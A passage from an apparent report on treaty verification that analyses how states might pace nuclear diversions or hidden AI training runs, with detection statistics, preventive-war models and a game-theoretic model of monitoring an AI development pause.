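So far, the violation in the running example has always proceeded at the same pace, which set the inspector's deadline. But a cheating state can choose how fast to proceed. A fast violation leaves the inspector little time. Slowing it down gives the inspector more time but may make the violation hard to tell from noise.

In nuclear safeguards, the two extremes are called abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, a plant operator removes a large amount of material within a short time, such as a week. In a protracted diversion, the operator removes small amounts over months or years until they add up to enough for a weapon. Each removal can be much smaller than the plant's measurement errors.

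### Balancing the books

Inspectors look for both kinds of diversion in the plant's accounts. The plant measures its stock at the start of a period, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves. The result is the book stock, which is what the plant should hold at the end. It then measures what it really holds and takes the difference:

material unaccounted for = book stock − measured stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, the difference would be zero. In practice it varies around zero, so the inspector has to allow for measurement errors.

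*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) calculates these errors for a model plant that extracts ten tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. The plant draws up a balance every five-day working week, with a standard error of about 4 kg. With α at 5%, a test on one week's balance would detect a loss of 13 kg in that week 95% of the time, and a loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, 64% of the time.

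A slow loss may not show up in any single week, so the inspector can test the running total of the balances instead. If the weekly errors were unrelated, the total for 60 weeks would have a standard error of about 31 kg. In the model plant it is 154 kg, about 1% of the plutonium processed in that time, because systematic errors repeat every week and add up instead of averaging out. A test on this total would detect a loss of 8 kg only 5.6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm.

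### The pattern that is hardest to detect

In 1981 Avenhaus and Jaech worked out how a violator should spread a fixed amount M over several periods and how an inspector with a fixed false-alarm rate should test for it. Avenhaus and colleagues restate the result for plants with correlated errors.

As in the game with fallible evidence, the inspector should test only the total, because this test has the same chance of detecting any plan that removes M.

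Proving that the inspector cannot guarantee more than this requires finding a plan against which no other test does better. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test against a known plan uses a weighted sum of the balances. The weights are all equal for the plan that is hardest to detect, so the best test against it uses the total.

In that plan, the violator takes an amount in each period proportional to the covariance between that period's balance and the total. If the periods are equally noisy and unrelated, the violator takes the same amount each time, as in the running example. In the model plant, the best plan is also almost even, and the violator takes about 1% more in the first and last weeks than in the others.

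More frequent balances do not increase the detection rate that the inspector can guarantee. With two periods, the total is

(opening stock + net flow 1 − middle stock) + (middle stock + net flow 2 − closing stock)

The middle stock cancels, and the result is the same as if nobody had measured it. The same happens with sixty periods.

Frequent balances let the inspector raise an alarm sooner, but to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it has to require slightly stronger evidence for an alarm at each test. In the model plant with two periods and a loss of 19.9 kg, a single test at the end detects 95% of violations. An inspector that also tests the running total after the first period can guarantee about 93%. Over 60 weeks, with a loss of 500 kg spread evenly, weekly tests of the running total reduce detection from 94.5% to 90.3%. That seems a small reduction in return for the chance of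 an early alarm.

The violator may respond to this haste. Avenhaus and Zamir solve a two-period game in which material taken in the first period does the inspector extra harm. As in the running example, the state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 2 if caught. When the extra harm is small, the state takes half the material in each period. When it is twelve times as large, the inspector lowers its first-period alarm threshold by almost half, and the state takes only 32% in the first period. The detection rate stays at about 40%. The state could abandon its plan after seeing the first balance, but in the equilibrium they calculate it never does.

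### Comparing tests at a model plant

The test on the total is best against the plan that is hardest to detect, but a violator may not follow that plan. It might be able to steal only at certain times, or not know how the plant's measurement errors are correlated. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore compared six tests on several loss patterns over 60 weeks, with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% and no recalibration of the instruments.

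The table gives results for a total loss of 50 kg. Two of the tests correct each new balance by subtracting the value predicted from earlier balances, which largely removes any measurement error that repeats every week. One checks each corrected balance separately, and the other applies a cumulative-sum rule like Page's.

| When the 50 kg disappears | Best test if the pattern is known | Running total | Single corrected balances | Cumulative sum of corrected balances |
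| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly over all 60 weeks | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Evenly over weeks 1–40 | 99.9% | 12% | 39% | 99.8% |
| Evenly over weeks 11–50 | 99.9% | 7% | 25% | 96% |
| In weeks 10–15 and 35–40 | 99.9% | 9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Every fifth week from 11 to 46 | 99.9% | 6% | 62% | 95% |

A violator that steals throughout all 60 weeks almost always escapes detection, while one that starts or stops partway through is usually caught. The corrected balances respond to changes, but a steady loss looks like a faulty instrument, so the correction removes it along with the real instrument errors.

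When the plutonium is removed over weeks 1–40, the cumulative-sum test detects nothing while the loss continues, because nothing changes until week 40. It raises the alarm in week 50 on average, ten weeks after the last of the plutonium has gone. An inspector with a deadline would have to count most of these detections as missed violations.

The alarm comes sooner when the loss begins after a clean period. A steady loss that starts in week 21 sets off the alarm around week 32 to 34, depending on the test. A six-week burst that starts in week 20 sets it off around week 22 to 24.

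The tests on corrected balances also do badly against large thefts that are steady enough. When 500 kg is lost over 60 weeks, the running total detects the loss 90% of the time, and the cumulative sum of corrected balances only 26%. No test was best against every pattern, so Avenhaus and colleagues suggest combining one test of each type and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. They warn against using all the tests at once because false alarms would get out of control. *Page's trend test*, more recent software documentation from Sandia National Laboratories, also mentions running two cumulative-sum tests on the same balances, one set for abrupt losses and the other for protracted ones.

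Better calibration may improve detection more than a better test would. If the plant recalibrated its instruments every week, the standard error of the 60-week total would fall from 154 kg to about 21 kg. A test on the total would then detect a 50 kg loss spread evenly over the 60 weeks about 78% of the time instead of 9%.

All these figures assume that the operator reports its measurements honestly. An operator that steals plutonium could also falsify the accounts, so inspectors need separate checks on the data.

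### The leak at THORP

A slow loss went unnoticed at Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield. The plant dissolved spent fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. A pipe cracked, and the liquid ran onto the floor of a sealed cell. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, the operator learned of the leak on 20 April 2005, at least eight months after it began. By then 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities of plutonium.

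The loss started slowly and then accelerated. The US Department of Energy reports that the leak may have begun in July 2004 and that the pipe probably suffered a major break around 15 January 2005. Nobody found the leak until three months later, when managers ordered a camera inspection because the material balances did not add up and there were signs of liquid in one of the cell's drainage sumps.

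Measurement noise does not seem to have been the main reason for the delay. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operator's inquiry found that more than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown. It also concluded that staff might have recognised the problem seven months before that if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures. According to The Independent's *Damning report reveals series of safety lapses at Sellafield*, the official investigation condemned "an alarm-tolerant culture" in which staff routinely ignored safety alarms and left safety equipment broken.

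According to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, the plant's safety case, the operator's argument that the plant is safe to run, had assumed that staff would detect and recover any such leak within a few days. Treaty negotiators could make a similar mistake if they calculated the detection delay from sensor quality alone, because people who have seen many harmless anomalies may apply a much higher threshold than the written one.

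A leak is easier to detect than a diversion in one respect, because nobody was trying to hide it. But nobody expected it either, and an agency that thinks a government might cheat would probably look harder at the same discrepancies.

### The best pace in the running example

In the running example, a violation adds 0.5 to each of twelve monthly readings, or 6 in total. Suppose the total has to be 6, but the state can spread it over any number of months n, and every reading arrives in time for a response. The sum of n readings has a standard deviation of √n, so the separation between compliance and violation is

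6 / √n

A slow violation is harder to detect from the readings because every extra month adds noise without adding signal. But it also has more time to leak. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a defector, a whistleblower or an intercepted message reveals the violation beyond doubt. The table is for an inspector who knows when the violation would have started and how long it would last, and who keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

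| Duration in months | Separation in standard deviations | Detection from readings | Chance of a tip-off | Detection from either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.5 | 97% | 5.9% | 97% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 79% | 11.4% | 81% |
| 12 | 1.7 | 53% | 21.5% | 63% |
| 24 | 1.2 | 34% | 38.4% | 59% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 22% | 62.1% | 70% |

With tip-offs, the violator does best by taking about 20 months, and the inspector still detects 59% of such violations. If the chance of a tip-off rose to 5% a month, the violator's best duration would fall to about 13 months and detection would rise to 75%.

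With the payoffs used so far, a detection rate of about 34% is enough to deter the state. Without tip-offs, the inspector can deter only violations that last less than about two years. A state that could take four years to cheat would gain 0.35 on average. But even a 0.4% monthly chance of a tip-off, or about 5% a year, makes cheating unprofitable at every pace. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore do more to deter slow violations than improving the sensors. This argument assumes conclusive tip-offs, but real tip-offs are often inconclusive.

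A violator also gains less from a slow violation if its benefits shrink with time. If the advantage lost half its value every four years because rivals caught up legally, cheating would not be worthwhile at any pace, even without tip-offs. An agreement that halts progress everywhere removes this disadvantage, because the legal frontier stays fixed while the violator catches up or passes it.

The table overstates the inspector's chances of detecting a fast violation in time, because some of the signal may arrive too late for a response to help. In the running example, a response takes two months. If a state completes the violation in four months, only the first two readings can help. They contain half the signal, so detection falls from 91% to 68%. If the state needs only two months, no reading comes early enough, however strong the evidence is. A state therefore gains from an abrupt violation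 when it is faster than the response. It also gains from a protracted violation if tip-offs are rare and the benefits last.

An inspector who does not know how quickly a state will carry out a violation needs more than one test. For example, the state could spread the same violation evenly over a year or commit all of it in one month. A test on the annual total with a 5% false-alarm rate detects 53% of violations of either kind, but only at the end of the year. Separate monthly tests, with the same 5% rate for the whole year, detect almost all one-month violations as they happen but only 18% of even ones. If the inspector uses both kinds of test and splits the 5% equally between them, they detect almost all one-month violations promptly and about 44% of even ones, which is about nine percentage points lower than with the annual test alone.

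### Declared chips and hidden clusters

For AI, a violator's pace depends mainly on how many chips it can use. As an invented example, suppose a forbidden training run needs 72 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips would take ten months. A state with a million declared chips could finish in three days if they could all work together efficiently. A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would take 20 months.

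If a state openly used its declared chips for a forbidden run, perhaps after expelling the inspectors, the likelihood ratio would be so large that the evidence would exceed any reasonable threshold for responding. But sanctions cannot stop a run that takes three days. Lowering the threshold would achieve almost nothing against this kind of violation. The inspector needs either a much faster response or a way to prevent the declared chips from doing forbidden work.

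The hidden cluster is the protracted case, and chip smuggling provides some evidence of how a state might acquire the chips for it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that AI chips with the computing capacity of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, the public evidence covers less than half of the smuggled compute.

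The smuggling of chips into China despite export controls suggests that many small shipments can add up to a large amount before outsiders know the total. Smuggling differs from cheating on a treaty, though, because the chips did not have to stay hidden after they arrived, and no inspectors were looking for them inside China.

In the 2026 supplement on covert projects to its scenario AI 2040, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much compute China could divert under a proposed agreement with the United States. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute at the start of the deal. The estimate assumes that China begins the diversion a year before the deal and carries it out competently, and that the United States competently carries out the group's proposed policies. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the beginning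 of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The estimate covers only what China could obtain without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". An inspector that responded to ambiguous evidence might stop some of these diversions earlier, so the amount of compute a state can hide depends partly on how strong the evidence must be before the inspector acts.

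Diversion before the deal causes a problem like the one at the model plutonium plant. If the hidden cluster is already running when monitoring begins, a test for changes will find none. To detect the diversion, the inspector has to compare the number of chips made with the number it can locate. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records from Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC would help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project thinks the parties could account for 98.5% of existing chips in this way.

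Unlike plutonium in a solution, chips can be counted exactly, so the uncertainty comes from missing or false records. But a 1.5% gap in the records of 200 million chips would still leave 3 million unaccounted for. Some of those would be broken, scrapped or badly documented, so an inspector could not treat the whole gap as evidence of a hidden cluster.

The group expects a covert project to progress slowly because it would have little compute. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal AI research uses roughly 100 million, or 200 times as many. At that ratio, the hidden cluster would need about 17 years to do a month of the legal research. The group also thinks others would very likely detect a project of that size eventually.

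This comparison is less reassuring if the covert project can use better algorithms. The group's plan restricts algorithmic progress but lets the stock of chips grow, partly because ideas can leak to a covert project and chips can't. If ideas leak anyway, or the project's researchers rediscover them, the violation needs less compute and produces a weaker signal. In the running example, if better algorithms halve the total signal of a two-year violation from 6 to 3, the readings detect it only 15% of the time, far too rarely to deter the state. With a 2% monthly chance of a tip-off, the overall chance of detection is still about 48%, mostly from tip-offs.

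## Acting before a rival acquires a decisive weapon

An inspector that finds a hidden training run late may have no mild response left. Sanctions take months to work, and bombing the data centre could start a war. Political scientists have studied this kind of choice mainly for nuclear weapons, usually in settings with no treaty to enforce. One state, here called the observer, watches a rival that may be building a weapon, and attacking hurts the observer even if its suspicion is right.

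Let c be the observer's loss from a war, and Δ its loss if the rival completes the weapon. If a war reliably prevents the rival from completing the weapon, the observer should attack when the probability that the rival is arming exceeds c/Δ. If c is larger than Δ, it should not attack even with proof that the rival is arming.

### An agreement without an enforcer

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, studies countries that have signed an arms control agreement but have no third party to enforce it. Each can cheat, and verification may miss the cheating. He asks when the agreement is worth having and what sustains it, both when countries move simultaneously and when they move in sequence. One paradox he finds is that countries use verification technology less often when it is better.

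The two-by-two inspection game shows why. When an inspection always exposed a violation, the inspector checked a third of the time and the state cheated 10% of the time. If an inspection exposes only half of all violations, the inspector checks two thirds of the time and the state cheats 20% of the time. The inspector's average loss doubles from 0.9 to 1.8, so the inspector would do better not to sign unless the agreement is worth at least 1.8 to it.

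The option of leaving the treaty also limits what cheating can achieve, because the injured side can start arming again. But this protects the injured side only if it can still catch up. A government that discovers a rival has already trained an AI model may regain the right to train its own too late to catch up.

### Attacking on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), the rival chooses whether to arm. If the observer can see that choice, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large and rapid shift in power. If the rival can arm undetected, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before the observer can stop it. Knowing this, the observer may attack without conclusive evidence.

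A simplified version with invented numbers shows how such wars arise. The rival first decides whether to start building a weapon, which lowers its payoff by 12. The observer finds proof 30% of the time if the rival is arming, and never if it is innocent. The observer then attacks or does nothing. A completed weapon raises the rival's payoff by 30 and lowers the observer's by the same amount. A war prevents the weapon but lowers the observer's payoff by 12 and the rival's by 20, whether or not the rival was arming.

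With proof, the observer attacks, because 30 is more than 12. Without proof, it attacks if the probability that the rival is arming exceeds 12/30, or 40%. If it never attacked without proof, arming would bring the rival

0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 − 12 = 3

on average. Every rival would then arm, and the observer would want to attack them all. If it did attack them all, no rival would waste 12 on a weapon. In equilibrium, 49% of rivals arm, and the observer attacks a fifth of the rivals against which it has no proof.

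The table gives the results for 1,000 rivals and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Rivals that arm | Attacked with proof | Attacked without proof, while arming | Attacked though innocent | Rivals that get the weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 488 | 146 | 68 | 102 | 273 |
| War costs the observer 6 | 263 | 79 | 37 | 147 | 147 |
| The weapon costs the rival 3 | 488 | 146 | 273 | 410 | 68 |

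When the observer would lose less by going to war, there are fewer wars in total, but more of them hit innocent rivals. Making the weapon cheaper has a larger effect. An attack on suspicion hurts innocent and guilty rivals alike, so it discourages arming only by wasting what the rival spent on the weapon. If the rival spent little, the observer has to attack very often to discourage arming at all.

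Better monitoring could prevent all these wars. If the observer found proof in more than 36% of cases, no rival would arm at the original price, and the observer would have no reason to attack. But this works only if the evidence never incriminates an innocent state, and a power meter cannot guarantee that.

The version with the cheap weapon fits AI best if a state can steal a finished model instead of training one. Copying also makes an attack less effective, since the rival may keep copies outside the data centre. If copies survive half of all attacks, a war prevents a loss of only 15 on average, and the observer has to be 80% sure before attacking. If they survive more than 60%, war is not worthwhile even when the observer has proof, and the threat of war no longer deters the rival.

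Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which the United States found no active nuclear weapons programme. One war cannot show how often the mechanism they describe operates. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that existing models predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift. In its model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and they fight less often as a result. This objection may apply especially to AI, because governments know little about how much power a new AI system would bring.

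### Waiting for news of a programme

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models an observer with more options. In each period, the observer either attacks or offers the rival a share of what they are disputing, and the rival either accepts the offer or goes to war. The rival's programme has two stages, and each period's investment may complete the current one. The observer sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. If the rival gets the weapon, the observer learns of it at once and makes larger concessions instead of fighting.

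Bas and Coe concentrate on the case where the observer would attack a programme that it knew to be in the second stage. They prove that, without a deal to stop the programme, the rival always invests in it. The observer therefore knows that the rival is arming and is unsure only how close the programme is to success. With each period that brings no news, the observer thinks it more likely that the programme has reached the second stage. After enough such periods, it may attack without proof.

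Suppose each period's investment has a 10% chance of completing the first stage and a 20% chance of completing the second. After six periods without news, the observer believes there is a 29% chance that the programme is in the second stage. This probability never exceeds 44%, no matter how long the observer goes without news, because a programme that had spent a long time in the second stage would probably have produced a weapon already. If the first stage were as easy to complete as the second, or easier, the probability would approach 100%.

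Bas and Coe's condition for waiting one more period, when the observer cares about the future almost as much as the present, amounts to:

chance of good news × value of good news ≥ chance of success × lasting loss from the weapon

A report that the programme is still in the first stage is good news because it lets the observer put off an attack. The lasting loss is the shift in power minus what both sides would lose by fighting. If the observer gets a report in 30% of periods, the chance of good news falls from 25% after one period without a report to 19% after six, while the chance that the rival completes the weapon in the next period doubles from 3.5% to 7%.

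An observer that attacked after six silent periods would have a 71% chance of hitting a programme still in its first stage. Bas and Coe call this a mistaken war because the attack comes too early, even though the rival was seeking the weapon all along. Every rival in the model seeks the weapon, so the model can't be used to estimate how often an inspector would attack a state that kept its word.

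Better intelligence can help the rival. If the observer attacks after any period without news, raising the chance of a report from 50% to 90% raises the rival's chance of getting the weapon from 3.6% to 10.5%, because more reports of a first-stage programme postpone the attack. But if the observer attacks only when it has proof of a second-stage programme, the same improvement cuts the rival's chance from 33% to 22%. Slowing a programme down, for example by sabotage, can also backfire because the observer then tends to wait longer. Bas and Coe infer several of these tendencies from simulations, and they found exceptions.

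The assumption that everyone sees the finished weapon would be a particular problem for a treaty inspector, because a state can train a model, copy it and tell nobody. The next table compares the two situations, using the same chances as before and assuming that no report arrives at any stage.

| Periods without news | Second stage, if success is visible | Second stage, if success can stay secret | Already finished, if success can stay secret |
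| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| 3 | 19% | 17% | 10% |
| 6 | 29% | 22% | 25% |
| 12 | 38% | 17% | 55% |

When a rival can finish a weapon in secret, a long enough silence suggests that the observer is too late. After twelve silent periods, the rival has probably finished, and an attack is less likely to catch the programme in its second stage than it would be after six. An observer that waits for its suspicion to grow may therefore miss the time when an attack would have been useful.

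Nuclear weapons already pose part of this problem. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in small or scattered laboratories, so monitors concentrate on the production of fissile material, which is easier to see. Large-scale training would be the corresponding step for AI. They also describe states that choose whether to hide a programme or race openly based on how good detection is. In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, the rival's pace depends on chance.

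Bas and Coe studied the spread of new weapons in an earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). They find that when one side already has the new technology, war is more likely if the other side's acquisition is likely and would cause a large, lasting shift in power. An AI lead could be short-lived, since the other side might steal the model too. The observer would then have less reason to fight, unless the first state to get the model could use it to stop everyone else.

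### Evidence from nuclear programmes

One of Bas and Coe's tests covers 22 episodes in which states pursued nuclear weapons. Some countries appear more than once, because a war, an attack or an agreement forced them to start again. Bas and Coe combined earlier data on preventive attacks with American intelligence estimates. They counted a programme as near success if the earliest likely date for a weapon was at most four years away.

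Contrary to earlier studies, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* concludes that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain the outcomes of most encounters between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a potential attacker. This agrees with the model, in which the observer waits to act until the programme seems about to succeed.

Bas and Coe had to guess at some of the coding because they mostly had to use American estimates, even when the potential attacker was another country, and lacked declassified records for the most recent cases. They report that their results hold without their changes to the attack data.

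Several attacks do not fit the idea that states wait until a rival's programme seems close to success. Israel struck Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Iraq repeatedly struck Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s. Bas and Coe classify all three programmes as still in the first stage and assume that no potential attacker thought them close to success. The attackers may have preferred to strike while the programme still depended on a single visible building. An inspector who expects an AI model to be copied as soon as it exists has a similar reason to act early.

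*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that theories of preventive war are hard to test because data on observed power do not show what leaders expected to happen. Intelligence estimates are better evidence of those expectations, but a government that already wants to attack may favour alarming ones. The four-year margin is a poor guide for AI, because an entire training run could fall between two annual estimates.

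### When the two sides can make a deal

The offers in the model above only keep the peace for another period. In a later theory, Bas and Coe find that a deal can end a programme only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Such deals are most likely either early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near.

An inspector can back a late deal with the threat of immediate conflict, and an early deal only with the threat of sanctions. But the late deal must also offer the rival more. A rival that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and continue its programme to get the better terms. An inspector that waits and then settles generously may therefore encourage the violations it wants to stop. The inspection games could not capture this effect because they did not include bargaining.

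Late deals look less promising for software, because inspectors can watch a state give up a half-built reactor, but nobody can easily verify that it has deleted every copy of an AI model. A deal made before training finishes avoids that problem, but the observer must then recognise a dangerous training run while it is in progress.

### Refusing to prove innocence

An innocent state could end a dispute by opening its facilities, but it may prefer not to. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a small power that may have developed weapons and can refuse inspections. A big power must decide whether to attack without knowing whether the weapons exist. Ambiguity can substitute for real weapons, giving the small power less reason to acquire them.

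Suppose a powerful state would gain 5 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 20 by attacking an armed one. It won't attack if it thinks the probability of weapons is above 20%, so an unarmed state benefits from being suspected that strongly. In Debs and Monteiro's game, by contrast, suspicion is dangerous because the weapon is unfinished and an attack can still stop it. A secret AI model would suit a policy of ambiguity because outsiders may be unable to tell whether it exists, or to destroy it if it does.

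A refusal is therefore uncertain evidence of a violation, although Baker and colleagues suggested that the parties could agree to presume a violation when one occurs. The strength of this evidence also depends on how the inspector responds to refusals.

As in the running example, a state gets +1 for an undetected violation, −2 for one that draws a response and −0.5 for a false accusation. Suppose an inspection finds 80% of violations and never accuses an innocent state, but also exposes secrets. The harm from this exposure is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across states.

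If every refusal draws a response, honest states refuse when exposure would harm them by more than 0.5, which is true of half of them. A violator gets −2 if it refuses and an average of −1.4, minus the harm from exposure, if it lets the inspectors in. It therefore refuses only when that harm exceeds 0.6, which is true of 40% of violators. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so a refusal is slight evidence of innocence.

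A less strict policy makes refusal more suspicious, because more violators take the risk of refusing. The ratio of violators' refusal rate to honest states' refusal rate peaks at about 1.7, when the inspector responds to 80% of refusals. Even then, a refusal raises the probability of a violation only from 5% to 8%, below the 10% needed for a response. If better inspection methods protected honest states' secrets well enough to halve the harm from exposure, only 20% of honest states would refuse under the same policy. The ratio would then be 5, and a refusal would raise the probability of a violation to 21%, which is enough for a response.

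Exposure may do much more harm than embarrassment. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. An inspecting state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspector could exploit in a later crisis or war. No agreement is possible if the least access that would satisfy the inspector is more than the inspected state can safely allow. This is most likely when forbidden and permitted work happen in the same facilities and the inspector cannot see enough from outside.

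In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections could help distinguish tests from earthquakes but also created opportunities for spying. The two sides had other disagreements. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive verification.

Inspectors at a data centre might learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, which facilities do military work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. If they also obtained the code or the model, they could take the capability home, unlike inspectors at a missile silo. Daley adds that better analysis makes it easier to infer such secrets from apparently harmless compliance data. The inspected state may then provide less data, leaving the inspector with more doubt and a reason to demand more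 access.

He proposes monitoring channels that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what information left the building. No one yet knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also wants monitoring to continue during training, because an inspector that discovers a forbidden run after the state has copied the model cannot prevent the breakout.

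## Response time and monitoring in models of an AI pause

A country that catches its rival breaking a pause in AI development can respond by resuming its own development. Resuming is less dangerous than bombing a data centre, but it works only if the country restarts before the rival gains a lead that matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines a game about this choice with a model of how fast one country could catch up with another that has stopped. Many of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A includes a five-year pause.

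### Deterring a secret advance

In Gan's game, two countries, a leader and a follower, can agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while they continue safety research. Each can then keep the agreement or advance in secret. The table gives the payoffs, which are the same for both countries, before either pays for monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
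| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

With monitoring, a secret advance produces a finding at a random time, at an average rate of m per month. If the finding arrives within the response window, w, the other country restarts AI development and both countries get the race payoff. Otherwise, the cheating country gets a payoff of 3.2.

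The chance that no finding arrives within w months is e^(−mw). If C is the payoff from a joint pause, T from a successful breakout and R from a race, a country complies when

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Subtracting R from both sides, dividing by T − R and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and here it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, a secret advance would go undetected for 31 months on average.

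Monitoring this weak has only a 32% chance of finding a breakout in time, so 68% of attempts would succeed. It still deters cheating, because a caught cheat ends up 1.5 worse off than if it had complied, while a successful one gains only 0.7. The deterrence condition is the same as in the running example without false alarms, and the detection rate is close to the 34% found there because the invented payoffs happen to be similar.

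The second condition is that both countries want to join. Monitoring costs each of them η for every unit of m, and Gan sets η at 27. A country joins only if C − ηm is at least R, so

m ≤ (C − R) / η = 1.5 / 27 = 0.056

An agreement is possible if some value of m satisfies both conditions for both countries. In the example, that requires a window of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months. Even then, a race remains an equilibrium, because neither country gains by pausing alone.

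A government might refuse to sign a treaty under which two out of three breakouts would succeed. Limiting the success rate to 10% would require monitoring that produces 0.19 findings a month at the start, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. The most monitoring they would pay for would detect 49% of breakouts.

Daley argues that how much doubt is acceptable is partly a political decision. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement could easily use the same tactic if the agreement relied on a 32% chance of detection.

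### How the window shrinks

Gan's follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. At first, 81% of its progress comes from diffusion, meaning ideas that it picks up from the leader, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. If the follower's own research closes a units of the gap each month and diffusion closes a share δ of what remains, it closes a gap of G in

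ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

This formula assumes that the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, but both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating later therefore closes the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
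| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it gets from a race. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout, so it can't be used to predict this change.

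A detection deadline that is short enough at the start of the pause can also become too long later. Detecting a breakout within ten months is soon enough at first, but can be too late if the breakout begins in month 12, because the follower then catches up in 8.6 months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make deterrence between AI powers temporary. Gan's model shows what determines how long deterrence lasts. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

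| Change | Last month in which the agreement can be supported |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A restart takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 10.8 |

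The pause in these calculations lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, less time remains than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. The game therefore no longer applies to the agreement with cheap monitoring after that date, though the agreement itself doesn't fail then.

A two-month delay, as in the running example, shortens the agreement by eight months. Matched safety research lengthens it by almost seven months, because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. They are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring.

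### Would the other country really restart?

A restart returns both countries to the race without further punishment. Iklé doubted that restoration alone would deter violations, but it can in this model because each country's payoff is 1.5 higher in the pause than in a race.

The country that receives the finding must still prefer restarting to waiting. It has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost no longer matters. By Gan's condition, restarting is better if

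(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Here Z is the value of strategic control, and χ is the share of it the country would win in a race. Y is the value of surviving, apart from control. The difference c − d is the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do. The left side is the strategic value a restart can recover, and the right side is the added cost and danger.

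In the example, Z is 4, χ is one half, Y is 1, the extra cost is 0.6, and the two probabilities are 20% and 40%. The left side is then 1.2 and the right side 0.8, so a restart is worthwhile.

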